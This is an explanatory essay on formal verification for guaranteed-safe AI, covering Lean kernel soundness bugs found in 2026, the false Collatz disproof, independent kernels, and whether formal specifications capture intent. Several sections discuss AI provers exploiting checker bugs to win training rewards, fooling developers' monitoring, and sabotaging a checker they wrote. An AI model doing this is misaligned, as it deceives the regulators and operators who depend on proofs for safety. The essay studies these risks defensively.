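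The kernel can check a compiled proof quickly. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that a new kernel checks all 2.5 million lines of Mathlib in about 100 seconds. If checking time grew in proportion to length, the Fermat proof would take about nine minutes and a billion-line library about eleven hours.

The largest libraries would cause problems well before then. De Moura mentions a project with more than 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of over a billion, and warns that the current way of running independent checkers can't handle developments of that size. The checkers need a more compact file format and a way to check incrementally, so that a change to one theorem doesn't force them to recheck everything. For a controller that changes every month, incremental checking would save time at each update.

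Independent checks are already possible for proofs of more than ten million lines. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, ran most of the checks on the original Riemann proof, according to Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026). But Buzzard had to borrow a computer from the company whose proof he was checking. A regulator would need its own computer to check a safety proof without trusting the developer.

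### Has verification become mainstream?

In December 2025 Kleppmann predicted that AI would bring formal verification into ordinary software engineering. His argument was mainly economic. For most software, the expected cost of bugs is lower than the cost of the proofs that would prevent them, so developers reasonably do without proofs. If proofs become cheaper, they could be worth writing for more software.

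Suppose a grid controller has a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a bug that causes a $1 billion blackout, for an expected loss of $1 million. A proof that prevents the blackout isn't worth buying for $4 million, but it is for $436,000, the total cost once finding proofs becomes 100 times cheaper.

Kleppmann also argued that developers need a way to trust AI-written code without reading all of it. He expected the proof process to become fully automatic within a few years, after which the main obstacle would be persuading people that the methods had become practical.

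The technical part of the prediction has held up very well. Less than a year later, agents were finding the proofs about Signal's library without human help. The evidence that ordinary developers have adopted verification is much weaker. Least Authority's *The Growing Use of Formal Verification in Software Security Audits* (2026) reports that formal methods are becoming more common in security audits, but the company sells such audits. Kim's *&Truth Raises $70 Million to Automate Formal Software Verification* (2026) reports that a start-up founded early that year raised $70 million to build verification tools on top of Lean. The investment shows that some people expect a market for these tools, but it doesn't show that the market exists yet.

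The standard library of Rust, a popular programming language, is a better test because a lot of other software depends on it. The Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering* describes a programme in which volunteers, academics and Amazon engineers contribute proofs. Computers now rerun thousands of these proofs automatically as the library changes, as they would if verification were routine. But the foundation doesn't expect a fully verified library soon.

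Low cost has not been enough in the past to get verified software adopted. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* gives the example of miTLS, a verified program for encrypting internet connections that researchers developed over ten years. Few people use it, partly because other software would need rewriting to work with it. Developers also may not pay even for a cheap proof, because users often bear most of the cost when software fails.

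Anthropic and Theorem's method avoids the rewriting, since it works on the compiled code of libraries that people already use. It doesn't solve the problem of incentives, and some organisations are slow to accept any change. According to the essay, operators of critical infrastructure can hesitate to install even urgent security fixes because they can't tolerate interruptions. Operators of power grids, which are among the most promising places for guaranteed-safe AI, may therefore be slow to use a verified controller even when the proof costs very little.

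## Can the proof checker be trusted when an AI writes the proofs?

The proof checker can mostly be trusted if people use more than one. In 2026 AI models found several errors in Lean's kernel that could have let it accept false theorems. Lean's developers fixed them and then released a new kernel with a proof of its own consistency. But users have to choose to run Lean's strongest checks.

### How training can reward a false proof

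Developers train provers by rewarding proofs that Lean accepts. If Lean's kernel has an error, a false proof that uses the error earns the same reward as a real one, and for a hard theorem it may be much easier to find. A model could learn to exploit the error without anything like an intention to deceive, because training reinforces whatever Lean accepts. The models that Tan trained to write Dafny programs similarly learned to exploit weak specifications. In his slides *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*, de Moura warns that such agents "will exploit every shortcut". He calls it essential for AI safety that the kernel be sound, meaning that it never accepts a proof of a false statement.

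One error can be enough to ruin everything, because any statement follows from a contradiction. In Lean, `False` is a statement that has no proof, and this theorem is valid:

```
theorem anything (bad : False) : 1 + 1 = 15 := bad.elim
```

The theorem is harmless as long as nobody can supply `bad`, a proof of `False`. If a kernel error lets someone supply one, they can prove any statement, including that a grid controller is safe.

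Before the summer of 2026, this risk looked remote. Carneiro (2024) notes in *Lean4Lean* that nobody reported a soundness bug in the kernel of Lean 3, the previous version, in its entire release history. In May 2026 Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026) reasoned in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* that because the kernel checks every proof, "AI output cannot compromise soundness".

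### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

Take any positive whole number. If it is even, halve it, and if it is odd, triple it and add one. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The Collatz conjecture is that the sequence always reaches 1, whatever the starting number.

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean project, written with AI assistance, that appeared to disprove the conjecture. The proof had no gaps marked `sorry`, and both Lean's kernel and nanoda, the main independent checker, accepted it. But it was invalid. According to *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a post on LessWrong, Kumar had found a bug in Lean and used it to draw attention to the launch of his company, which relies on a rival checker.

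The bug concerned inductive types, which are types defined by a list of the ways to build their members. A whole number, for example, is either 0 or the successor of another whole number. Some definitions are nested, such as a tree defined as a node with a list of smaller trees. Lean's kernel converts a nested definition into a simpler one, and it could drop unused parameters in the process. According to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), the kernel then never checked the contents of those parameters, so a proof could put a meaningless expression there and derive a contradiction from it. Ordinary Lean code can't trigger the bug because another part of Lean catches such expressions first, but a malicious program can bypass that part.

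On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's project to a short proof of `False` and reported it. The developers proposed a fix within an hour. A corrected version came out the same day (Lean, 2026).

Chris Bailey wrote nanoda separately in a different programming language, and it didn't have this bug. It had an unrelated one, in a check on expressions that extract part of a data structure. Nanoda's developers had fixed that bug about a week before the report on Lean's kernel, but a week-old version without the fix accepted the false proof. The proof contained an expression that this version wrongly accepted, in the place that Lean's kernel didn't check.

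Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, though he can't rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda. Breitner suggested that AI models had just become good enough to find such bugs. An earlier fix supports this explanation. On 22 July, according to Lean's release notes, the developers fixed a different kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model.

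The episode also shows why two checkers can give less protection than one might expect, since a prover may look for a false proof that both will accept. If each checker missed one false proof in a thousand, both would miss only one in a million, but this calculation assumes that the misses are random and independent, which doesn't hold for such a prover.

### The August bug hunt

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then helped Lean's developers search the kernel with an AI model specialised in cybersecurity. The model found several more programming mistakes by 1 August, and OpenAI's internal models later found three more ways to prove `False`. The table lists five errors from the episode that could have let the kernel accept a false proof from an untrusted source. The details come from de Moura's account and Lean's release notes for August and September.

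| Kind of error | Release with the fix | Did nanoda accept the false proof? |
|---|---|---|
| Part of a nested definition went unchecked | 28 July | Only an old version, through an unrelated bug |
| Some types escaped the special rules for true-or-false statements | 10 August | No |
| The result of a comparison depended on earlier comparisons | 14 September | No |
| The kernel carried on when it couldn't classify an expression | 14 September | Yes |
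| A memory counter overflowed | 14 September | No |

The error with comparisons came from an attempt to save time. The kernel often has to check whether two expressions are equal, and it stored the results. If it had found that A equals B and that B equals C, it also treated A and C as equal, even where its direct test would not have confirmed this. The kernel could therefore give different results for the same pair at different times. An OpenAI agent used this inconsistency to construct two different false proofs.

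The memory counter is part of Lean's runtime, not its logic. The runtime is the software that supports every compiled Lean program, and it counts the references to each object in memory so that it can delete objects no longer in use. The counter had 32 bits, enough for about 4.3 billion values. A proof designed to push it past that limit could corrupt an object the kernel was still using and so produce a proof of `False`. This required a computer with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory.

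Each of these errors needed a deliberately constructed input, so none would have arisen by chance in an honest proof. The practical risk was therefore small for mathematicians checking their own work, but guaranteed-safe AI has to account for a prover that constructs such inputs.

### Audits and independent kernels

Some false proofs can pass the checker without a kernel bug. In September, soon after Claude formalised Fermat's Last Theorem, a security company published a "proof" of the theorem that fitted in a screenshot. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes how it worked. Lean had a function for extracting part of a text. For extreme inputs, the function's mathematical definition and its compiled program gave different answers, one an empty text and the other the words "a truly marvelous proof". A proof that used both answers could conclude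 that the two texts were equal, which is a contradiction.

Listing the axioms that a theorem depends on exposes this trick immediately. Lean can produce this list, and its guidance is to accept only the three standard axioms. If a proof relies on the result of running compiled code, the list includes an extra axiom, which shows that the reader must also trust the compiler. A gap marked `sorry` also appears as an extra axiom.

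A tool called Comparator automates this audit. The user gives it a trusted file with the theorem's statement and a list of permitted axioms, and it checks that the AI's proof proves that statement and uses no other axioms. Comparator exports the proof from a sandbox as plain data, with no programs that could run on the user's computer. It couldn't stop the Collatz proof because the error was in the kernel that did the final check.

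Lean's developers responded by making it easier to use several kernels. De Moura reports that since October, a single command can export a project and recheck it with the official kernel and four others. The command also runs a version of the official kernel that stops if its memory becomes corrupted. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public site, tests 36 checkers written in languages from Rust to COBOL on 97 invalid proofs. In late November, the official kernel and nanoda rejected all 97, while a checker written in Fortran accepted six.

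In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) argues that more kernels are the wrong remedy. Paulson, who has worked on Isabelle for decades, thinks that Lean's kernel does too much. For example, it has built-in rules for inductive types. Other proof assistants, such as HOL Light, have only a few basic rules of logic in the kernel, and programs outside it construct lists, trees and recursive functions from those rules. This takes much more work, but a mistake in the construction can't produce a contradiction. Paulson recommends HOL Light, HOL4 or Candle (a verified version of HOL Light that Kumar helped to write) to anyone whose main concern is soundness.

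Paulson also thinks it is wasteful to store complete proofs for independent checkers to read. He compares the practice to towing a spare car everywhere and finding, when the first car breaks down, that the spare doesn't work either. As of 30 July, he knew of no case in which such a checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed.

The bug hunt soon produced counterexamples, since nanoda rejected the false proofs for three of the five errors in the table. The testers were looking for bugs, so it is still unclear how often a second checker would help in ordinary use. But stored proofs are especially valuable when nobody trusts the prover, because a regulator can take the exported file to another computer and check it with any kernel, including one that didn't exist when the AI wrote the proof.

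Paulson's criticism of the kernel itself has held up better, and Lean's developers are partly acting on it. Arthur Adjedj is working on simpler kernels. Breitner has written a tool, lean-inductive-models, that constructs any inductive type from five very basic ones and uses ordinary Lean proofs to show that the result behaves correctly. The tool caught both false proofs that the OpenAI agent had built from stored comparisons.

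The checkers are also less independent than their number suggests. Mario Carneiro's lean4lean had the same bug as the official kernel in July because its treatment of inductive types was copied from the official one. A perfect score in the Arena only shows that a checker can reject the kinds of false proof that people have already thought of.

### A kernel with its own proof

Breitner, who works for the organisation that develops Lean, wanted a checker proven never to accept a false theorem. On 30 July he asked Claude to write one that would use a simpler logical system to justify every step it took. It was too slow for large libraries, and he abandoned it after a few weeks. Its successor, con-leche, doesn't need to justify each step, because a single proof covers everything it checks. Claude wrote con-leche and the proof under Breitner's close supervision.

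The proof works by translating Lean into set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics. Each type becomes a set, and the things of that type become its members. A statement in Lean is also a type, and its members are its proofs. `False` becomes the empty set. Claude proved that such a translation exists for every collection of definitions and proofs that con-leche accepts. If con-leche accepted a proof of `False`, the translated proof would be a member of the empty set, which is impossible.

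This argument assumes that its set theory is consistent. Con-leche follows a translation by Carneiro, which relies on the standard axioms, ZFC, plus the assumption that some extremely large infinite sets called inaccessible cardinals exist (*Lean4Lean* states the exact requirement). Some assumption like this is unavoidable, because Kurt Gödel showed that no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, finds some reassurance in a 1997 paper that showed how to translate ZFC into a theory like Lean's, and a version of that theory back into ZFC with inaccessible cardinals. A contradiction in this set theory would shock mathematicians, and it is one of the least likely reasons for a proof about a power grid to fail.

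A more practical worry is that Lean's official kernel, which checked the consistency proof, may still have an unknown bug that could have made it accept a flawed proof from Claude. Other checkers reduce this risk, since the Arena's tests include Con-leche's own files, and nanoda and most of the other checkers accept them.

The consistency proof also applies only to con-leche's source code, not to the compiled program that a computer runs, so it would not have ruled out an error like the overflowing memory counter, which was in Lean's runtime. To cover such faults, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into a Rust version called con-ron, then used a tool called Aeneas to prove that con-ron follows the same checking algorithm. For a compiler or runtime fault to let a false proof pass both kernels, Lean and Rust would need faults with the same effect, which de Moura considers very unlikely.

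Con-ron has its own assumptions. Aeneas has to convert the Rust code into Lean correctly, or the proof will be about a different program. Both kernels also depend on the processor they run on, so a careful user would run each on a different kind of computer.

### Has an AI cheated Lean without being asked?

On 3 December Breitner wrote that he had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless someone had explicitly asked it to. He had seen only publicity stunts in which people made an agent look sneaky. Breitner was closely involved in repairing the kernel, so he would probably have heard of a public case. But laboratories train their models in private, where he might not hear of an exploit, and some exploits could have gone unnoticed. Agents may also have had little reason to cheat if they could find real proofs of most of the theorems they worked on.

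The LessWrong post describes a $256 bet by Max, one of its two authors, that within a year someone will publish an AI-generated Lean proof of a significant result that passes Comparator but contains a flaw experienced Lean programmers will need at least 48 hours to find. Flaws in the statement count as well as exploits. His main reason is that reinforcement learning keeps producing models that cheat. He adds that it's unclear whether OpenAI deliberately searched for all the kernel bugs it found or came across some when models cheated during training.

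The other author, Thomas, writes and reviews programs that extend Lean. He also expects models to cheat and people to find more bugs, but he thinks experts would notice a false proof quickly. They can examine the exported file with many tools, and a trick that gets past the kernel is likely to look odd in at least one of them. For instance, the malformed definition in the Collatz proof causes an error as soon as someone writes it out as ordinary Lean code. He is less confident about a small exploit hidden in a very large project, since models can now write 100 million lines.

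Their disagreement is therefore mostly about how fast people would notice an error. In mathematics, a delay of two days does little damage because people can withdraw the theorem, but if the proof is about a grid controller, the controller could cause a blackout in that time.

Both authors also worry about what cheating would do to the model. If training rewards a model for getting false proofs past the kernel and the developers' monitoring systems, the model will probably become good at fooling people too. A weak checker could therefore make the prover itself more dangerous. Developers could reduce this risk by rewarding only proofs that several up-to-date kernels accept.

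### What a safety case would need

Breitner's observation would add little to a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. The good behaviour of today's agents doesn't show how a more capable prover would behave, so the checks have to work even if the prover tries to get around them.

For the grid controller, someone independent of the developer would have to approve the theorem's statement, export the proof from a sandbox and audit its axioms. They would then check the proof with con-leche, con-ron and at least one kernel of a different design, on computers that neither the developer nor the AI controls. If any kernel rejected the proof, the controller would stay disconnected until someone found out why. All the kernels would need to be up to date, since the latest version of nanoda would have rejected the Collatz proof. The operator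 should also keep the exported proof and recheck it whenever someone finds a new kernel bug.

Claude wrote con-leche and might also write the proof about the controller. An AI that wanted a false proof accepted could try to leave a weakness in the checker. The consistency proof protects against this as long as people have read what it states and kernels the AI didn't write have accepted it.

These checks also have to become routine. In November, Buzzard wrote on Xena that he recommends a set of tests for AI-written Lean code, and that nobody had yet run them systematically on OpenAI's October papers, though he had no reason to expect failures. Failing to check a mathematical paper thoroughly usually does little harm, but a regulator would have to make the checks compulsory before anyone connects a controller to the grid.

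Overall, this part of guaranteed-safe AI became stronger in 2026. Before July, people trusted a single kernel too much, and AI let attackers search for its errors with little effort. But developers can use AI to search for errors too, and once they fix one, attackers can no longer use it against an up-to-date kernel. Developers also now have a kernel whose consistency proof rules out programming mistakes of the kind behind the Collatz proof. For an AI prover, exploiting a badly written specification would probably be an easier way to get an unsafe controller approved than exploiting the kernel, since every kernel will accept a correct proof of the wrong statement.

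## Does a checked proof say what people meant?

A checked proof shows that the formal statement is true, but that statement may not match what its author meant, and no proof assistant can check whether it does. People can mostly ensure a match for theorems, which usually have a settled meaning, and for software with a narrow purpose, but nobody has a good way to do so for a requirement such as "does no harm".

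### Statements that look right

Buzzard gives a short example on his blog, Xena. This is a slightly reworded version:

```
def looksLikeFermat : Prop :=
  ∀ x y z k : ℕ, 2 < k → x ^ k + y ^ k ≠ z ^ k
```

The symbol ∀ means "for all", and ℕ is Lean's type of natural numbers. The code compiles and looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, but the statement is false because ℕ includes 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A correct statement would also require *x*, *y* and *z* to be positive.

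This mistake would surface when someone tried to prove the statement, because a false statement has no proof. A mistake that makes the statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. A lecture for VIASM (2026), a mathematics institute in Hanoi, gives an example meant to state that every prime above 2 is odd. The Lean version assumes that *p* is prime and that *p* equals 4. No number meets both assumptions, so the theorem is true but applies to no prime.

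An engineer could make a similar mistake about the power grid:

```
theorem neverShort (supply demand : Nat) : 0 ≤ supply - demand :=
  Nat.zero_le _
```

This theorem looks like a guarantee that supply always covers demand, but it would hold for any controller, including one that shut down every power station, because natural numbers can't be negative. In Lean, 3 − 5 is 0 when both are natural numbers.

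An expert can spot these errors in a line or two of code, but some statements depend on far more. The file that states the classification of finite simple groups imports over 250,000 lines, and a reader would have to find and check the roughly 5,600 that contain the relevant definitions. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, relies on more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib, which still lacks some of the concepts the statement needs.

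Buzzard thinks that by far the strongest evidence that Axiom stated the classification correctly is that its system proved the statement. If the code defined one of the 26 exceptional groups wrongly, the real group would probably be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false. This reasoning is much weaker for a safety specification, because an error that loosens the specification's limit makes the theorem easier to prove. Engineers should therefore be suspicious if a safety proof is surprisingly easy.

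Sometimes the Lean code states a different theorem from the one in the paper, as in about 38 of OpenAI's October papers. One of them claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved more than the corollary, but a reader who knew only that the paper came with Lean code could easily assume that it proved the conjecture.

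### Is a faithful translation always possible?

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, argue that the difficulty goes much deeper than careless coding. In one test of proof translation, they gave GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, a wrong proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof rewrote the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is wrong because at *x* = 0 it gives −1 instead of 1. When they asked for a Lean version, the model used the correct form, (*x* + 1)(*x* − 1)², and Lean accepted the result. Anyone who used the Lean code to check the original proof would have wrongly concluded that it was correct.

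They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. One lemma is about solving an equation in which a known function *F* determines an unknown one. According to OpenAI's paper, bounds on the first *m* + 4 derivatives of *F* are enough to bound the first *m* derivatives of the solution. The closest theorem in the Lean code requires bounds on the first *m* + 5.

The Lean proof needs the extra derivative because its argument is cruder. Both proofs break *F* into waves labelled by pairs of whole numbers *k* and add up a bound for each wave. Each controlled derivative of *F* improves the bound on a wave by a factor of about 1 + |*k*|, and solving the equation uses up one factor. With four extra derivatives, the bounds shrink like 1/(1 + |*k*|)³. Their sum is finite because any power above 2 is enough in two dimensions. The Lean proof reuses a general result that works with the fourth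 power, so it needs a fifth derivative.

Bastounis and colleagues point out that Lean has not checked OpenAI's written proof, though they accept that the theorem is correct and don't claim that the written proof is wrong. The lack of checking matters to mathematicians who want to learn from the written proof, but much less to someone who relies on a safety theorem, because any valid proof of the right statement will do. It would become a problem if a regulator approved a grid controller after reading an English explanation that didn't match the formal proof.

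Their theoretical argument applies to statements too, so it bears more directly on safety. Suppose a textbook defines *n* as the smallest natural number for which a certain equation has no solution in natural numbers, then sets *r* = 1/(*n* + 1) and states that (*r* + 1)² = *r*² + 2*r* + 1. The algebra is trivial, but if the equation has a solution for every *n*, then *r* doesn't exist and the statement has no meaning to translate.

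The equation *x* + *y* = *n* is such a case, since *x* = *n* and *y* = 0 always solve it. Lean still accepts a translation, because its function for finding the smallest member of a set returns 0 when the set is empty. So *n* becomes 0, *r* becomes 1, and both sides of the remark equal 4.

A translator that always gets this right would have to work out, for any equation of this kind, whether *n* exists. No algorithm can do that. Turing proved that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. This is called the halting problem, and even a machine that could solve it would fail at the translator's task. Bastounis and colleagues can make the task harder still, without limit, by using more complicated definitions. They conclude that faithful translation is, informally, "harder than any computational problem".

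This limit applies to a translator that has to handle every possible sentence. Provers have a similar limit, since no algorithm can decide which statements have proofs, yet AI systems prove hard theorems. A translator could also require a proof that *n* exists before translating a sentence. It would reject some meaningful sentences, but it wouldn't give a meaningless one a false meaning. Bastounis and colleagues themselves say that a faithful translator must sometimes refuse to translate. If a sentence in a specification contains an unsolvable problem, engineers can write a simpler one. A limit on voltage, for example, contains no such problem.

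*From Dependency to Compositionality* (2026) accepts the theorem and adds that a program can always list candidate readings of a sentence, even though no program can choose the faithful one in every case. This suggests that software could list the possible readings and a person could pick one.

The practical record is a better reason for caution than the theorem. In spring 2026 Meta announced that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, producing 45,000 checked declarations. Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users who examined the results. Meta had reported that 56 per cent of the target statements in one book were done, but one of these users, Jack McCarthy, could not find any that were accurate. Meta had checked for faithfulness mainly by using other AI models.

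Lean's error messages don't ensure that a formal statement means what people intended. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) found that this feedback helps models write statements that compile, but also exposes more statements that compile but mean the wrong thing.

AI reviewers may do better with a narrower question. When Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to look for discrepancies in the Navier–Stokes lemma, it found the extra derivative in under four minutes. But they had told it which lemma to examine, and they then had to confirm the answer by hand, which they describe as delicate and very time-consuming.

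### A faithful statement with a loophole

Even a perfect translation can miss what people wanted if the original wording did. The mathematician Charles Fefferman's official description of the Navier–Stokes problem, from 2000, lets a solver choose among several versions. Two of them allow an external force, such as gravity, on the fluid. OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler*, the Lean code accompanying the proof, states exactly those two.

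Most experts had been thinking about a fluid with no external force. Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the proof relies on a very contrived force unlike anything in nature. Three mathematicians soon showed that the method can't work without one. Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago said in September 2026 that the prize problem was settled but the main problem remained open.

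The consequences here were mild, because mathematicians could see what the theorem said and keep working on the version they cared about. But the wording had been public for 26 years, and few people had considered that the equations might blow up only with an external force. An AI that searches for the easiest way to meet a safety specification could similarly find a loophole that the specification's writers had missed. If the specification were for a power grid controller, they might not learn of the loophole until it caused a blackout.

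### What should a program do?

Most software has no official statement of what it should do. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of the request "given a list of integers, remove duplicates". For the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, one person might expect 1, 2, 3, 4, keeping one copy of each number, while another might expect 1, 3, 4, dropping every number that repeats. Either reading makes a good specification, and a prover could verify a program for each. Lahiri, who works at Microsoft Research, uses "intent gap" for the difference between what a user means and what a program does. Only the user can say whether a specification is right, so there is no answer key to test it against.

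People also miss errors in specifications that they read carefully. Lahiri describes one for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. It had two conditions:

- Every element of the result is in both lists.
- The result contains no repeats.

Expert reviewers had labelled this specification "strong". But an empty result meets both conditions, so a program that always returned an empty list would pass. The correct version requires that an element is in the result if *and only if* it is in both lists. In the same evaluation, automated checks found three specifications that people had labelled wrongly and two that were inconsistent because of copying errors.

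Those checks use examples for which someone has supplied the right answer. A specification is sound if it accepts the right answers and complete if it rejects wrong ones. To measure completeness, software alters the right answers and counts how many altered answers the specification rejects. For the lists 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4, the right answer is 2, 3. The faulty specification accepts it, so it passes the soundness test. It also accepts 2 alone, 3 alone and the empty list, so it fails the completeness test. Engineers can run these tests before anyone has written the program.

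### Ways to check a specification

When experts have already agreed on a formal statement, it is safest to use that statement. The Fermat and Riemann proofs were convincing partly because a tool could confirm that they proved Mathlib's own statements. Building such agreement takes work. *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (Rute, December 2025) opened a discussion among Lean users because both amateurs and professional mathematicians had begun to present Lean code as evidence for their claims. For a new grid controller, the nearest equivalent would be a formal version of the grid's technical standards, which many companies could share and inspect.

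If there is no trusted statement of what a program should do, people can judge examples of its behaviour. TiCoder, which Lahiri helped develop, uses an AI to write several versions of a program and looks for inputs that give different outputs. The user then sees one of those inputs with a possible output and says whether the output is right. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly rose from 40 to 84 per cent with TiCoder. The study was small and used short programs.

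The same approach could work for the requirement that a hospital never loses its electricity. Software might show an engineer a case where the power line fails and the hospital's generator starts ten seconds later, and the engineer would say whether that is acceptable. If it is, the specification has to allow short gaps, and if not, the hospital also needs batteries.

In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) try to remove the need for human judgement on most statements. An AI translates a rule into logic, then back into English, then into logic again. A solver checks whether the two logical versions are equivalent. If they aren't, the system identifies the faulty step and tries to repair it. On 150 traffic rules, repair raised the share of equivalent pairs from 45–61 per cent to 83–85 per cent. Equivalence is evidence of a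 faithful translation but doesn't guarantee it. If a model translates "unless" as "if" in both directions, the two logical versions will be equivalent but both wrong.

Existing code or tests can also supply the specification, as they did for lf-lean and the no-crash proofs. In lf-lean, people at Theorem had to review only the program that generated the specifications, not each translation, so ten times as many translations would have required no more review. This method carries over any mistakes in the original code or tests, and it can't supply a specification for a new requirement.

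Written standards are another source of precise descriptions. Lahiri describes 3DGen, in which AI agents turned the English documents that define network formats into such descriptions, using automatically generated tests as feedback. Another program then produced verified code from the descriptions. 3DGen has handled 20 formats, including the one computers use to look up web addresses.

Engineers can also prove facts that should follow from a specification. For the exceptional groups, an agent could prove that each group in the Lean code has the number of elements given in the literature (7,920 for the smallest). For the grid, agents could prove that at least one realistic situation meets all the assumptions, a check that would have exposed the "prime" that equals 4. They could also prove that a controller known to be dangerous violates the specification. The theorem `neverShort` would fail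 that test because no controller violates it. AI makes these proofs easy to produce, so a reviewer could ask for hundreds.

All of these methods reduce how much people have to read, but none removes the reader entirely.

| Method | What a person still has to judge | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with a trusted statement | The trusted statement, once | The agreed wording has a loophole |
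| Testing on examples | The right answer for each example | Nobody thinks of the example that matters |
| Translating back and forth | Cases where the versions disagree | Both versions contain the same error |
| Deriving it from code or tests | The program that derives it | The original code or tests are wrong |
| Proving expected consequences | The list of consequences | A wrong definition has all of them |

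An InfoQ interview with Gabriela Moreira on formal methods makes a similar point about software teams. AI can write the tedious code that connects a specification to a real program, so that engineers can replay the specified behaviour and see where the program departs from it, but people still have to decide which behaviour is correct.

For a narrow system such as a grid controller, the amount people still have to review seems manageable. A reviewer might read a few pages of limits, judge some unusual scenarios and look through a list of proved consequences. These checks fail in different ways, so using them together should catch far more errors in the specification than any one of them would.

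### Why harm is harder to specify than a crash

A crash happens inside the computer. A formal model of the processor and operating system defines exactly which events count as a crash. The definition is the same for an image viewer and a grid controller. Two engineers who saw the same run of a program would agree on whether it had crashed.

The same action can harm people or protect them, depending on the circumstances. When electricity runs short, operators sometimes cut off a few districts to stop the whole grid from collapsing. The specification "never disconnect a customer" would forbid this and could cause a much larger blackout. "Disconnect no more customers than necessary" allows it, but someone then has to define "necessary". Engineers could instead use limits that a regulator approves, such as keeping hospitals connected and restoring every district within two hours. A proof would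 then show that the system stays within those limits. If the regulator forgot people who depend on medical equipment at home, the proof would guarantee them only that their power returns within two hours.

Most of the methods above are hard to apply to a general-purpose assistant. No trusted formal statement of harmless advice exists. People can judge examples, but they will disagree about many of them, and even thousands of agreed answers wouldn't settle what the assistant should say in a new conversation. Developers can't derive the specification from an older assistant, because there is none whose behaviour everyone accepts as correct. They could list some expected consequences, such as never giving instructions for making a nerve agent, but even these contain terms that need definitions. Miranda doubts that AI can take over this part of the work, remarking that "wanting isn't obviously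 a thing you can outsource".

Developers could still prove narrower facts about the software around the assistant. For example, they could prove that the assistant can't make a payment without the user's approval or open files outside a certain folder. Engineers can define those events almost as precisely as a crash. Such proofs would limit the damage the assistant could do directly, but they wouldn't stop it from persuading the user to approve a bad payment.

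## Can the world and the AI system be modelled well enough for a proof to matter?

Engineers can model some narrow systems, such as power grids, well enough for a proof to be worth having. Nobody can yet do the same for human bodies, minds or societies, which are involved in many of the harms that people fear most from AI. The weights of a large neural network describe it almost exactly, but that description is too big for today's verifiers to handle. Better provers help with some of these problems, but they can't show that a model matches the world.

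### Levels of world model and specification

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from 0 to 5 and specifications from 0 to 7 by how much safety each would provide if it worked. A system can be at different levels on the two scales. In their table, a causal model is one that can predict the effects of an action.

| Level | World model | Specification |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions are implicit in the training data | None |
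| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | A group of people judges whether the system is safe |
| 2 | AI-generated causal models, tested against models that people made | Ordinary language, which an AI interprets |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Handwritten rules for a few properties that are fairly easy to formalise |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound simplifications of the laws of physics | Logical rules in which neural networks recognise some human concepts |
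| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | AI-written rules made of parts that people have audited |
| 6 | – | Handwritten rules for comprehensive safety |
| 7 | – | Everything people might want, in every context |

A grid controller would probably be at level 3 on both scales, with equations that experts have checked and a few handwritten limits. A level 5 world model covers every possible world, and few useful specifications hold in all of them. With such a model, engineers could prove that the controller never sends a command to disconnect a hospital, but not that the hospital has electricity, because in some possible worlds a storm brings down the power line.

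For systems too complex to model by hand, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having AI write the models as programs that experts can read. Another option is to keep many candidate models and update each one's probability based on how well it predicts. Relying on a single learned model is risky because it can make wrong predictions with high confidence in new situations, which powerful AI is likely to create.

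People are especially hard to model. The proposal is to allow for a set of things they might do, as the grid model does for demand, so that nobody has to predict details such as when households cook dinner.

Dalrymple and colleagues also answer the objection that the world is too complex to model adequately. They argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated harmful plans, the world must be predictable enough to model. But the AI needs good predictions only for the plan it carries out, while a proof needs a model that is right about everything the system might do.

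### A small chance of a wrong model

A world model is adequate if it allows for everything that could really happen and that bears on the specification. The basic limit on any guarantee is then

P(harm) ≤ P(harm if the model is adequate) + P(the model is inadequate).

Suppose engineers prove that a controller has at most a one-in-a-million chance of causing a blackout this year, but there is a 1 per cent chance that their model is inadequate. The chance that the controller causes a blackout is then at most 0.000001 + 0.01 = 0.010001, or just over 1 per cent. Proving that a blackout is impossible in the model would lower this limit only to 1 per cent. Halving the chance that the model is inadequate would nearly halve the limit.

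The formula assumes that a wrong model always leads to harm. A more exact version multiplies the last term by the chance of harm when the model is wrong. If a backup controller prevents nine out of ten of those blackouts, the limit falls to about 0.1 per cent, which is still about a thousand times the figure in the proof.

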